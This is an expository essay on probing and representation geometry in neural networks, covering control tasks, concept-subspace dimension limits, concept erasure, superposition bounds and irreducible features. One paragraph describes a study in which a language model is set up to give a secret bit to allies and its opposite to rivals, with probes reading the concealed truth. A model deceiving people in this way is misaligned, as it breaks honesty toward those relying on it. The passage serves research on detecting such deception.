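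*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a harder baseline for probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. The same words appear in the test sentences, so a probe can do well on new data by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

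| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, up to 45 dimensions | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network also learned most of the random ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. In the second row, restricting the linear probe to a ten-dimensional projection of the activation lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 points on the random ones, so the extra dimensions mostly gave the probe more capacity to memorise.

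Selectivity also distinguished trained layers from untrained ones when accuracy barely did. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising individual words.

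*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects, however, that these random tags don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task just memorises each word's tag. High selectivity therefore rules out memorising words, but not other shortcuts.

Controlling for a different shortcut requires assigning the random labels differently. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and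 another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position.

### Held-out conditions

Testing a linear probe on new examples of familiar kinds does not rule out an arbitrary boundary. Suppose a network assigns each kind of sentence a random point in a high-dimensional space, and every new sentence of that kind lands near the same point. A probe for grammatical number will then work on new sentences of these kinds, even though the points for plural sentences have nothing in common except that they happen to fall on the same side of the probe's boundary.

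Neuroscientists have a test for this. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct response and whether it earned a reward depended on the image and on which of two contexts applied. The context switched without warning. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

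Bernardi and colleagues used two measures:

- *Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 splits, tested on new trials from the same conditions.
- *Cross-condition generalisation performance* is the accuracy of a decoder on conditions that it never saw in training. For example, the decoder might learn to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials and then face unrewarded ones.

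Random points score the maximum on the first measure and at chance on the second. By Cover's count, a linear classifier needs only seven dimensions to make every split of eight points in general position, and recordings from hundreds of neurons have many more dimensions than that. It is therefore not very surprising that most splits were decodable, including ones irrelevant to the task. The second measure was more discriminating. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from activity in one area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, with an accuracy of about 0.9, but its performance across conditions, which is the second measure, was at chance.

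In the four-dimensional example from the previous section, a probe trained to read grammatical number from present-tense sentences would also work on past-tense sentences, because making a sentence plural always adds the same vector. The cross-condition test detects this regularity, but ordinary decoding does not.

Bernardi and colleagues found the same contrast in an artificial network they trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were above 4. All 35 splits of the digits were linearly readable from the network's last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96, but only the two splits it was trained on generalised to new digits better than chance.

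The evidence that this property matters for behaviour is weaker than it first appears. In all three brain areas, cross-condition performance for context was significantly lower before the monkeys' errors than before correct responses, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly. But in two of the areas the average drops were similar, at 0.069 and 0.065 for cross-condition performance and 0.063 and 0.053 for decoding, and the decoding drops were not significant because the estimates were much noisier.

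A high-dimensional representation can still generalise. If four conditions form a square, a linear decoder cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Moving the corners out of the plane makes this possible. Bernardi and colleagues found by simulation that cross-condition performance stays high under a wide range of such distortions, but too much distortion lowers it. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates this with a ring. A classifier is trained to separate top from bottom on the left half of the ring, then tested on the right half. It does well if the ring lies flat in a plane and worse if the ring extends into more dimensions. Researchers could run the same test on the weekday circle.

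A probe that works under one condition can fail badly under another. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a language model played a game in which it was supposed to give a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. For allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer were always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could have been tracking either. On rival cases, that probe scored 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it got the truth almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, although it also had more data. The truth was linearly readable in both conditions, but the first probe's success on ally cases was not evidence of that.

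### Why a small k is not enough

All these counts assume a linear reader. As explained in the previous section, a claim can be empty even at k = 1 if the reader is unrestricted, because projecting onto almost any line gives different activations different values. A single value can determine everything about a text only if different texts also have different activations.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts have zero probability of giving the same activation at the last token. The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth components, random starting weights and a limited text length, after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. Projecting the last activation onto almost any direction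 therefore gives a number that identifies the whole prompt, and so determines every concept whose value depends on the prompt.

This holds for exact numbers. A number stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so it cannot distinguish more texts than that.

Corfield and colleagues show that a reader can also fit almost anything with few settings, without being an enormous lookup table. Their example is a classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(bx), with b as its only adjustable setting. With b = π, points at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all get a plus. Adding 10π to b changes the first label to minus, adding 100π changes the second, and adding 1,000π changes the third, in any combination. The pattern continues for any number of points, so this one-dimensional reader has an infinite VC dimension. Their main point holds, but Corfield and colleagues go slightly too far when they write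 that the classifier can fit every labelling of any finite set on a line. No value of b gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus, plus.

Some concepts, such as the time of day, vary continuously, and their activations may form a smooth curve or surface instead of separate points. Hassler Whitney proved that if such a curve or surface is bounded and has m dimensions, almost every projection onto 2m + 1 dimensions keeps its points distinct and adds no kinks.

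Flattening a space along some direction merges two points only if the line joining them runs in that direction. Choosing two points on an m-dimensional surface takes 2m numbers, and choosing a direction in d dimensions takes d − 1. As long as d − 1 is larger than 2m, almost every direction avoids all the joining lines, so flattening along it removes one dimension without merging any points. We can repeat this until 2m + 1 dimensions are left. A closed curve has m = 1, so it can be flattened to three dimensions without crossing itself. Flattening it to two can make it cross itself, as the shadow of a tangled wire loop on a wall usually does.

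If the time of day traces a closed curve in a layer with 4,000 dimensions, almost every three-dimensional subspace stores it when the function used to read it out is unrestricted. A limit of k = 3 therefore excludes almost nothing. Causal tests that allow arbitrary non-linear maps have the same problem.

### The price of linear access

The linear-readout claim is much harder to satisfy. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs when it represents many features by adding them together. If at most s features are active at once (they write this number as k), the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to s with non-linear decoding and to s² with linear decoding.

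The number of dimensions the proof requires grows with the square of the number of active features because a probe responds slightly to other features' vectors, and these responses add up. With s active features, keeping each unwanted response below ε/s keeps the total error below ε. Random vectors do this if the space is large enough, but halving their typical overlap takes four times as many dimensions. For a million yes-or-no features and an error below one half, which is enough to tell yes from no, the proof guarantees success with about 5,500 dimensions when five features are active at once and about 22,000 when ten are.

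The lower bound shows that no cleverer arrangement avoids most of this cost. Imagine a square table that lists how strongly each probe responds to each feature's arrow:

1. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature.
2. The table's rank, meaning the number of independent rows it has, is at most d. A known theorem implies that a table of low rank with such a diagonal has at least one sizeable entry elsewhere. This also applies to every large enough group of features.
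3. A result from graph theory then implies that some single probe responds noticeably to at least 2s other features.
4. At least s of those responses have the same sign. A text in which exactly those s features are active pushes the probe's error above ε.

Allowing a threshold does not help much. Garg and colleagues proved almost the same lower bound for yes-or-no features when each probe only has to score above a threshold for "yes" and below it for "no". Passing the score through an increasing function, as an artificial neuron does, makes no difference.

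They also found that good linear access constrains the arrows surprisingly little. All the features' arrows can point in nearly the same direction, and each probe can be nearly perpendicular to the arrow it detects, but this requires long vectors. If every arrow and probe has length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must nearly line up with its feature's arrow, and the arrows of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

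A layer can therefore be wide enough to store a set of features but too narrow for linear probes to read them all, whichever vectors the network uses to represent them. At such widths, the linear-readout claim must be false for at least one feature, even if the storage claim is true.

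## Where a dimension limit could come from

A limit on dimension has to come from somewhere other than the search it limits, or researchers could raise it after each failure. It can come from the concept itself, since a concept with few values needs few dimensions, or from the other features in the layer, which also need room. If neither provides a limit, researchers can measure how many dimensions the concept takes up, provided they decide beforehand when to stop counting.

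### A concept with c values

Two points always lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and in general c points lie in a flat set of at most c − 1 dimensions. Subtracting the average point turns this set into a subspace. If a network represents each value of a concept by one point, a yes-or-no concept needs one dimension and the seven weekdays need at most six. Guerner and colleagues use this limit of c − 1 dimensions.

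Counting functions gives the same number, six. A function of the weekday assigns a number to each of the seven days, so it takes seven numbers to specify. One of these seven degrees of freedom is a constant offset, which a probe's bias supplies. That leaves six independent functions for a linear probe to read, such as "Is it Monday?" through "Is it Saturday?" (the answer for Sunday follows from the other six). A layer can make all six independent functions readable, or fewer. If the days lie on a circle, only two are readable, the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

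*LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing a concept from activations, makes the limit exact for linear readout:

1. The average score that a linear function gives to a class is the score of the class's average activation. If all the classes have the same average activation, they all get the same average score, and a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess.
2. The eraser therefore only has to remove the differences between each class average μ_j and the overall average μ.
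3. If p_j is the share of examples in class j, these differences satisfy p₁(μ₁ − μ) + … + p_c(μ_c − μ) = 0. Any one of them follows from the others, so at most c − 1 are independent.

For 18 parts of speech, the eraser removes 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360. It repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions that classifier uses. Taking 360 as the dimension of part of speech would overestimate it by a factor of about 21.

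The guarantee covers classifiers trained to minimise a convex loss, such as logistic loss, but other linear classifiers can still have better than chance accuracy. Suppose four singular sentences have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 on some axis, and four plural sentences have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, so the eraser removes nothing, yet a threshold at 0 classifies six of the eight sentences correctly.

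The eraser can remove fewer than c − 1 dimensions. In the four-dimensional example, the averages for the seven weekdays lie on a circle, so erasing the weekday removes two dimensions instead of six. If all the kinds of sentence are equally common, erasing "plural or past, but not both" removes none. The "yes" sentences have (1, 0) or (0, 1) as their last two coordinates and the "no" sentences have (0, 0) or (1, 1), so both groups average (0.5, 0.5) and the eraser leaves the concept intact.

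*MANCE* (2026) removes leftover information of this kind. After LEACE makes the two class averages of a yes-or-no concept equal, a non-linear probe can still recover the concept if the classes spread out in different directions. MANCE compares the classes' covariance matrices, which describe how each class spreads, and removes the two directions in which they differ most. In the example, "yes" sentences vary along (1, −1) and "no" sentences along (1, 1). Removing both directions erases the concept, but also number and tense.

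Removing a yes-or-no concept, for which c − 1 is 1, can therefore mean removing three dimensions. Even that may not be enough, because MANCE follows these steps with another one aimed at any remaining non-linear information. The paper also chooses to keep two extra directions in all 119 of its settings, on the grounds that further ones are noise, but mathematically two classes can differ in hundreds of directions. The c − 1 limit applies only to what a linear probe can read from the class averages, and the activation can store other information about the concept.

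For concepts with many values, the limit is too loose to be useful. Time of day has 24 values by the hour, 1,440 by the minute and 86,400 by the second. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, counting by the second puts the limit far above the dimension of the whole space. For a concept with an open-ended list of values, the limit depends on how many values the dataset happens to include. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted a subspace to 40 speakers, c − 1 was 39, but that number had little to do with how the network represents speakers in general.

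### Simplices and random word lists

A simplex is a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a line segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron. If a concept with c values uses all c − 1 dimensions available to it, its values are the corners of a simplex. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent categories this way in their last layer. The paper represents each category, such as "mammal", "bird" or "fish", by a vector, and the set of categories by the shape with those vectors as its corners.

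A poster on the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, states that k values must form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions if, roughly, suitable activations can give the values any probabilities.

The days of the week show why this takes so many dimensions. If the word vectors of the seven days lay on a circle, any day could get the highest score in the last layer, because the activation could point at it. But no activation could make Monday and Thursday the two most likely days. An activation that scored them equally would give higher scores either to Tuesday and Wednesday or to Friday, Saturday and Sunday. A model completing "The class meets on Mondays and Thursdays, and the next one is on" needs a mixture of Monday and Thursday. To allow every mixture of the seven days, the vectors need all six dimensions.

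This predicts the dimension before anyone measures it, though only for the last layer. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts a similar prediction for image classifiers. Papyan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the final layer of a classification network tends to place its categories at the corners of a simplex, a pattern known as neural collapse. Later work extended the result to language models by treating next-word prediction as a kind of classification. If training treated the weekdays as seven unrelated labels, we should expect them to span six dimensions, so it is informative to find them on a circle, which needs only two.

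The count of c − 1 dimensions also holds when categories have subcategories. Park and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, the direction from "plant" to "animal" is perpendicular to the differences among mammals, birds, fish and reptiles. The first distinction takes one dimension and the differences among the animal groups take three, so plants and the four animal groups, five categories in all, take four dimensions. When the researchers added the plant-to-animal vector to activations in the model Gemma-2B, the log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by an average of −0.06. The standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so the balance between individual pairs of words did shift.

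Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this geometry arises trivially in spaces with many dimensions. They found simplices for made-up categories of unrelated things, and also for real categories after replacing the model's word vectors with random ones.

The objection is correct about the shape. Four points in a space with 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, which almost never happens by chance. Finding a simplex therefore means finding no special arrangement. The same is true of the seven points in six dimensions, which a linear classifier can label in any way.

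In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park accepted that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and pointed to a second version that added more. Park also noted that, besides the shape, the theory predicts that the words in each category will be concentrated at its corner, though in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

Park and colleagues tested this second prediction, which could have turned out to be false. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, keeping only categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and measured how far the other 30% projected onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. For the nouns, held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, which turns every category into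 a random list, held-out words also scored near 0.

Testing on held-out words is as essential here as it is for probes in a wide layer. A category with 50 words has only 35 in its training set, and in 2,048 dimensions even a random list of 35 words can nearly always be fitted perfectly.

"Monday" has few synonyms, so for weekdays the spread has to come from different contexts. Suppose we collect activations for each day from 100 sentences. The seven averages would span at most six dimensions in any network, even if we shuffled the labels. We can instead test whether activations from new sentences land near the average for the right day. With shuffled labels they would not, and we would have no reason to expect the averages to lie near a plane.

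### Room for other features

A second limit could come from the other features the layer represents. If each feature has its own k-dimensional subspace and all the subspaces are perpendicular, a layer with d dimensions has room for at most d/k features. With d = 4,096, that is 4,096 features at k = 1, 64 at k = 64 and only one at k = d, so a concept that takes up the whole space leaves no room for the layer to represent anything else.

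Superposition loosens this limit by letting features overlap slightly. Engels and colleagues call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if no unit vector in the first has a dot product above δ with any unit vector in the second. By a standard result, the number of δ-orthogonal single directions can grow exponentially with d. In 4,096 dimensions with δ = 0.1, choosing directions at random already yields about 28,000.

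For subspaces of dimension k, Engels and colleagues prove that it is possible to fit in at least

(1/k) e^(C₁dδ²/k²)

of them, where C₁ is a constant. They start with a large collection of nearly perpendicular arrows and divide it into groups of k, each of which spans a subspace. Small overlaps between single arrows can add up when we combine arrows within a group, so two subspaces may overlap about k times as much as two arrows. The arrows therefore have to be k times closer to perpendicular at the start, which divides the exponent by k².

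This guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. At k = 64 and d = 4,096, k² equals d, so the two cancel and the exponent is C₁δ². For any realistic constant, the formula then guarantees less than one subspace, although 64 exactly perpendicular ones exist.

The upper bound in Engels and colleagues' theorem contains an error. The stated bound, e^(C₂(d − kδ log(1/δ))), still allows an exponential number of subspaces at k = d, even though the only d-dimensional subspace is the whole space. Their proof gives a different bound, e^(C(d − k)δ² log(1/δ)), which correctly falls to 1 at k = d. They note that the gap between their lower and upper bounds is very large.

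A more direct calculation gives usable numbers. Let S be the sum of the projection matrices for m subspaces, each of dimension k. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

1. Each projection has trace k, so S has trace mk.
2. The trace of S² is smallest when S is spread evenly over all d dimensions, so it is at least (mk)²/d.
3. The trace of S² is also mk plus the overlaps between subspaces. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each contributes at most kδ².

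Putting these together gives mk/d ≤ 1 + (m − 1)δ². Whenever k/d is larger than δ², it follows that

m ≤ (1 − δ²) / (k/d − δ²).

For d = 4,096, the limits are:

| Dimension k of each subspace | Most subspaces if perpendicular | Upper bound if overlaps reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | None from this formula |
| 41 | 99 | 101,376 |
| 42 | 97 | 3,899 |
| 64 | 64 | 176 |
| 512 | 8 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

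Superposition helps greatly with small subspaces but hardly at all with large ones. The change comes at a subspace dimension of k = δ²d, which is about 41 here.

Engels and colleagues' multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis holds that activations are sums of many more than d "low-dimensional" features in δ-orthogonal subspaces, but it doesn't specify a maximum dimension. The rest of the hypothesis implies one. If δ is 0.1, d is 4,096 and the features all have the same dimension, that dimension can't exceed 41, because the space can't hold even d features of dimension 42. Since the limit follows from the hypothesis, a defender can't raise it just to accommodate one concept that doesn't fit.

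The defender can still raise the tolerance δ. At δ = 0.2 the limit becomes 164, so δ also has to be fixed in advance. The features don't have to be the same size, either. One feature could fill 3,000 dimensions and leave 1,096 for the others. Packing limits the total dimension, but it limits the dimension of a particular concept only if we know the number and size of the other features.

Networks also may not keep their features nearly perpendicular. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, the arrows, scaled to length one, have dot products of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the other pairs. The network could work with these overlaps because the features were rarely active together. Concepts that never occur in the same text could in principle share a large subspace without interfering.

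### Measuring the smallest sufficient subspace

If neither the concept nor the other features determine the dimension, researchers can estimate it. An appendix by Engels and colleagues gives a suitable definition. They call a subspace a "representation space" for a set of prompts if replacing the part of one prompt's activation in that subspace with the same part of another's always produces the second prompt's answer. They note that the whole space trivially qualifies, and they call a representation space minimal if none of lower dimension exists.

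Asking for the smallest such subspace replaces a claim that is always true with a number that can differ between networks. The definition also avoids the problem of unlimited readers, because the only reader is the rest of the network, which nobody can adjust to make the claim true. However, the answer depends on the chosen prompts, so Engels and colleagues did not make this their main definition.

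The smallest sufficient dimension can be much higher than the number of quantities a concept involves. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains how. Suppose a concept has one continuous value z between 0 and 1. If the activations lie along a straight line, a linear function can read z, but not z² or any other nonlinear function of z. For the next layer to get these functions by weighted sums alone, the network has to bend the line into more dimensions. To make every polynomial up to order p readable this way, the paper uses a curve in p + 2 dimensions, with one for each power from z⁰ to z^p and one more to keep all the activations at the same length.

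Let z be the number of decades since 1950, ignoring the fixed length. The 1980s are the years with z between 3 and 4, and no single threshold on a straight line separates them from both the earlier and the later decades. On the curve (z, z²), the function 7z − z² − 12 separates them. It is linear in the coordinates z and z², and it equals (z − 3)(4 − z), so it is positive only between 3 and 4. A curve with one bend is therefore enough to pick out any single decade. Separating alternate decades from 1950 to 2020 requires a polynomial of at least order six, because its sign must change six times.

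Distances between activations can also force a curve into many dimensions. Modell and colleagues propose that nearby values have similar activations and that the similarity falls as the values move apart. If a network made the activations for any two years at least ten years apart perpendicular, every tenth year from 1900 to 1990 would give ten perpendicular vectors, and time would need at least ten dimensions. By Whitney's result, storage alone would need no more than three, so any further dimensions have to serve some other purpose, such as linear access or the control of distances.

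The plots by Modell and colleagues fit this account. In GPT-2 small, the activations for the years of the twentieth century form a curve that bends through at least three dimensions. The order of the years along the curve has a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. In Mistral 7B, the weekday and month loops look like circles from above but also bend into a third dimension. Modell and colleagues reduced the data to three dimensions to plot it, so the full number of dimensions may be higher.

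The estimated dimension of the weekday feature has therefore risen from one to two and then to at least three, each time because someone found more structure. The third dimension is consistent with the finding that the days are in calendar order, but it means that "the weekday feature is two-dimensional" described only the most visible part of the feature.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, replaced inspection with a stopping rule. An ordinary probe predicts one given target, such as the year. The "Manifold Probe" instead finds the function of the year that a linear readout predicts best, then the best-predicted function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each function corresponds to one dimension of the curve. Modell used activations from the language model Llama 2-7b for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and for 17,381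 places in the United States, with half of each set for training and half for testing.

The search added functions until their R² on the test half stayed below zero. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average, so a negative value means the probe did worse than a constant guess. Readability improved over the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. For places, three functions were consistently much easier to read than the rest, although two numbers, latitude and longitude, are enough to specify a place.

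Modell then examined the top five functions of time and the top 32 of place at layer 16. After a rotation that makes functions easier to interpret, the time functions roughly separated the decades, and many of the place functions picked out individual states. Modell chose how many functions to examine, so these numbers are not estimates of the full dimension, but they are far above the one dimension expected for time and the two expected for place.

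Under this rule, nobody can adjust the count to suit a theory. But a function with a test R² of 0.001 adds a whole dimension, just like one with an R² of 0.9, so more training data would probably raise the count by making more weak functions detectable. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the text, which can't be quite true of songs and films, since styles and titles change over time. Some of the dimensions it attributes to time may belong to genre.

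Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested whether a small subspace is sufficient for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They corrupted the examples, which lowered accuracy, and then copied part of the activation from an intact prompt into the corrupted run. In Llama-3-8B, copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096 restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying everything outside that subspace restored none of it, and copying random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

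The random subspaces, which are of equal size, show that size alone does not explain the result. They can't establish that 68 is the minimum dimension, which would take a search through smaller subspaces with a fixed target for how much accuracy they must restore. The subspaces found in the experiment would have failed if that target were 80% instead of 78.8%. The theory behind the experiment predicts that the relevant subspace will be small, but not how small. Its central assumption is that tasks vary within a subspace of dimension r, where r can be anything from 1 to d, including the trivial case r = d.

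The measured subspaces, which have 68 to 73 dimensions, are too large for superposition to help much in fitting many of them into the model. At most 60 subspaces of this size could be mutually perpendicular in this model, and at most 149 could fit with overlaps of up to 0.1. If the model handles thousands of families of tasks, most families must share dimensions or use smaller subspaces.

Only the figure for parts of speech followed from a limit known beforehand. Modell's rule was set in advance but would have allowed any number of dimensions. A measurement of that kind can't refute a subspace claim by itself, because any result would be taken as the dimension. But it can supply the limit for the next test. A researcher could estimate the dimension of release year from songs, fix that number, and then check whether the same subspace works for films and books. If films needed ten more dimensions,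 that would count against the claim.

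## Irreducible features

Limiting the dimension directly prevents the whole space from counting as a feature. Engels and colleagues proposed instead that a subspace can have any number of dimensions but counts as one feature only if it does not split into smaller features. This condition rules out catch-all features such as "weekday, number and tense", as the four-dimensional example showed. Statisticians had tried the same condition nearly twenty years earlier, and their results show how much it can achieve.

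### Independent subspace analysis

Suppose three microphones record three people talking at once, so that each recording is a different weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis recovers the voices by looking for weighted sums of the recordings that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. The method assumes that each source is a single number at each moment. Some sources consist of several numbers that depend on one another, such as the two coordinates of a point moving around a circle. Independent subspace analysis looks for groups of numbers that are independent of one another, while allowing the numbers within a group to be dependent.

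Many earlier versions of independent subspace analysis fixed the size of the groups in advance, which gives unreliable answers when the real groups have other sizes. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, mixed a two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard algorithms on the result 100 times. None of the algorithms ever recovered the original mixing, although two of them kept the sources apart.

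If the groups can be any size, the task is trivial, because one group can contain all the numbers, leaving none outside it for the group to depend on. Without some restriction, Theis wrote, "no decomposition would be enforced at all". The same problem arises when k = d. Theis therefore required each group to be irreducible, meaning that it contains no smaller group that is independent of the rest.

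With this requirement, the decomposition is unique apart from trivial differences, such as the order of the groups or the choice of coordinates within a group. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) sketches a proof, and Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proved the result for any random vector with finite covariance. Gaussian (bell-shaped) parts are an exception. In a round Gaussian cloud, any two perpendicular axes are independent, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

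Because the decomposition into irreducible groups is unique, the group sizes depend on the data and not on the choice of theory. If a vector consists of irreducible groups with one, two and three dimensions, no other theory can give a different set of sizes.

However, the theorem sets no upper limit on those sizes. Theis acknowledged that if the whole vector is irreducible, the only decomposition is the trivial one, with a single group that fills the space. An example is a set of points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 300 dimensions. If one coordinate is close to the radius, all the others must be close to zero, so the coordinates depend on one another. Rotating the sphere changes nothing, so they remain dependent for every choice of axes, and the sphere is one irreducible component with 300 dimensions.

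A similar dependence can arise in language models. Before training a sparse autoencoder on the model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 64. If we split such an activation into two perpendicular parts, a and b, their lengths satisfy |a|² + |b|² = 4,096. The length of one part determines the length of the other, so the parts can be independent only if neither length ever changes. A feature that is active in some texts and absent from others therefore can't be exactly independent of the rest of a rescaled activation.

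Noise has the same effect, because no two groups in measured data are ever perfectly independent. Theis noted that a strict search would then always return the whole space as one block. Theis's algorithm ignores any dependence below a threshold. In a simulation with noisy matrices built from ten blocks of one to six dimensions, a threshold of 0.1 recovered every block size. But the block sizes it finds depend on the threshold, and Theis called the choice of threshold "non-trivial".

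### Separable features and mixtures

Engels and colleagues define a k-dimensional feature as a function that assigns k numbers to some of the inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. The weekday feature, for example, is active on texts that mention a day of the week. To test whether a feature splits, we can rotate and shift its coordinates in any way and then divide them into two sets, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice makes at least one of these conditions true:

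- It is *separable*: a and b are statistically independent.
- It is a *mixture*: b is exactly zero some of the time, so the feature then occupies only the dimensions of a.

The first condition excludes pairs of unrelated features that happen to be active together. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example. The second condition is meant to exclude features that are never active together. Their example is a "one-hot" code for dog breeds, in which each breed has its own axis, with the value 1 for that breed and 0 for all others.

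They built this condition into their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, which holds that

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each f_i is a low-dimensional irreducible feature and the matrix V_i places it in its own subspace. Only a few features are active at a time. Choosing the whole activation as the only feature is no longer a solution, unless the activation really does not split.

Gutch and Theis's theorem doesn't extend to this hypothesis. The dimensions of the groups in their decomposition add up to d, so there can be at most d groups, but superposition involves more than d features. The theorem also covers only the first condition, independence. It therefore doesn't rule out that two researchers could correctly find different sets of irreducible features in the same layer.

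### Two measures of degree

Because real features rarely meet either condition exactly, Engels and colleagues replaced each with a measure of degree. The separability index S is the mutual information between a and b, for the rotation that makes it smallest. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another, so a separable feature has S = 0. The ε-mixture index M is the largest share of the feature's values that fit inside a thin band:

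M is the largest share of inputs, over all vectors v and constants c, for which |v·f + c| is less than ε times the root mean square of v·f + c.

In two dimensions, the band is a narrow strip across a cloud of points. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1. A high S and a low M suggest an irreducible feature.

Here are the exact values for some idealised features whose possible values are equally common:

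| Feature | S | M at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional Gaussian cloud | 0 bits | 8% |
| Number and tense, on perpendicular axes | 0 bits | 50% |
| Seven dog breeds, one-hot | at most 0.59 bits | 86% |
| Seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle | 1.95 bits | 29% |
| Continuous circle | infinite | 22% |

A Gaussian cloud is separable because it always has a pair of independent axes, but it is not a mixture because no thin strip contains much of it. The "Labrador" coordinate is zero for six of the seven dog breeds, so a thin strip can contain 86% of them. A thin strip across the weekday circle can contain at most two of the seven days, or 29%.

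The weekdays are also far from separable. With Monday at the top of the circle, each day has a different horizontal coordinate, so that coordinate determines the day's height. The height takes four values, one for Monday and one for each of three pairs of days, and the two coordinates share 1.95 bits of information. No other rotation makes them share less. On a continuous circle the shared information is infinite, so Engels and colleagues sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid before measuring it.

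A strict test of separability would not work because it would reject the standard example of a separable feature, latitude and longitude. Ushuaia in Argentina lies at about 55° south, and Bangkok lies at about 100° east. If latitude and longitude were independent, some town would also lie at 55° south and 100° east, but that point is open ocean.

A more serious problem is that Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts, while Theis allows any invertible linear map. Suppose the "cat" and "happy" features from the start, with the arrows (1, 0) and (1, 1), are each present in half of all texts, independently of the other. The four possible activations, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), form a slanted parallelogram. Theis's method can turn it into a rectangle and recover the two independent features. Rotations and shifts cannot, so the pair is not separable under Engels and colleagues'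 definition. Its S is 0.5 bits, because the first coordinate determines the second in half the cases. Superposition makes non-perpendicular arrows unavoidable, so two independent features can be misclassified as one when the index is used, especially if their arrows are far from perpendicular.

### The exact definition of a mixture

Engels and colleagues write the mixture condition as

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b),

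where w is between 0 and 1 and δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. The p(a, b) on the right stands for the distribution of the remaining cases. The formula doesn't restrict these cases, except that they can't overlap with the first part.

Read literally, this makes every feature with finitely many values a mixture, including the weekday circle. Suppose the days are seven exact points and b is the horizontal coordinate, shifted so that Monday has b = 0. No other day has the same horizontal coordinate as Monday, so b is zero one seventh of the time. The formula then holds with w = 1/7, and Monday is the lower-dimensional part. The same argument works for any finite set of points in two or more dimensions, because there is always a direction along which one point has a value that no other point shares.

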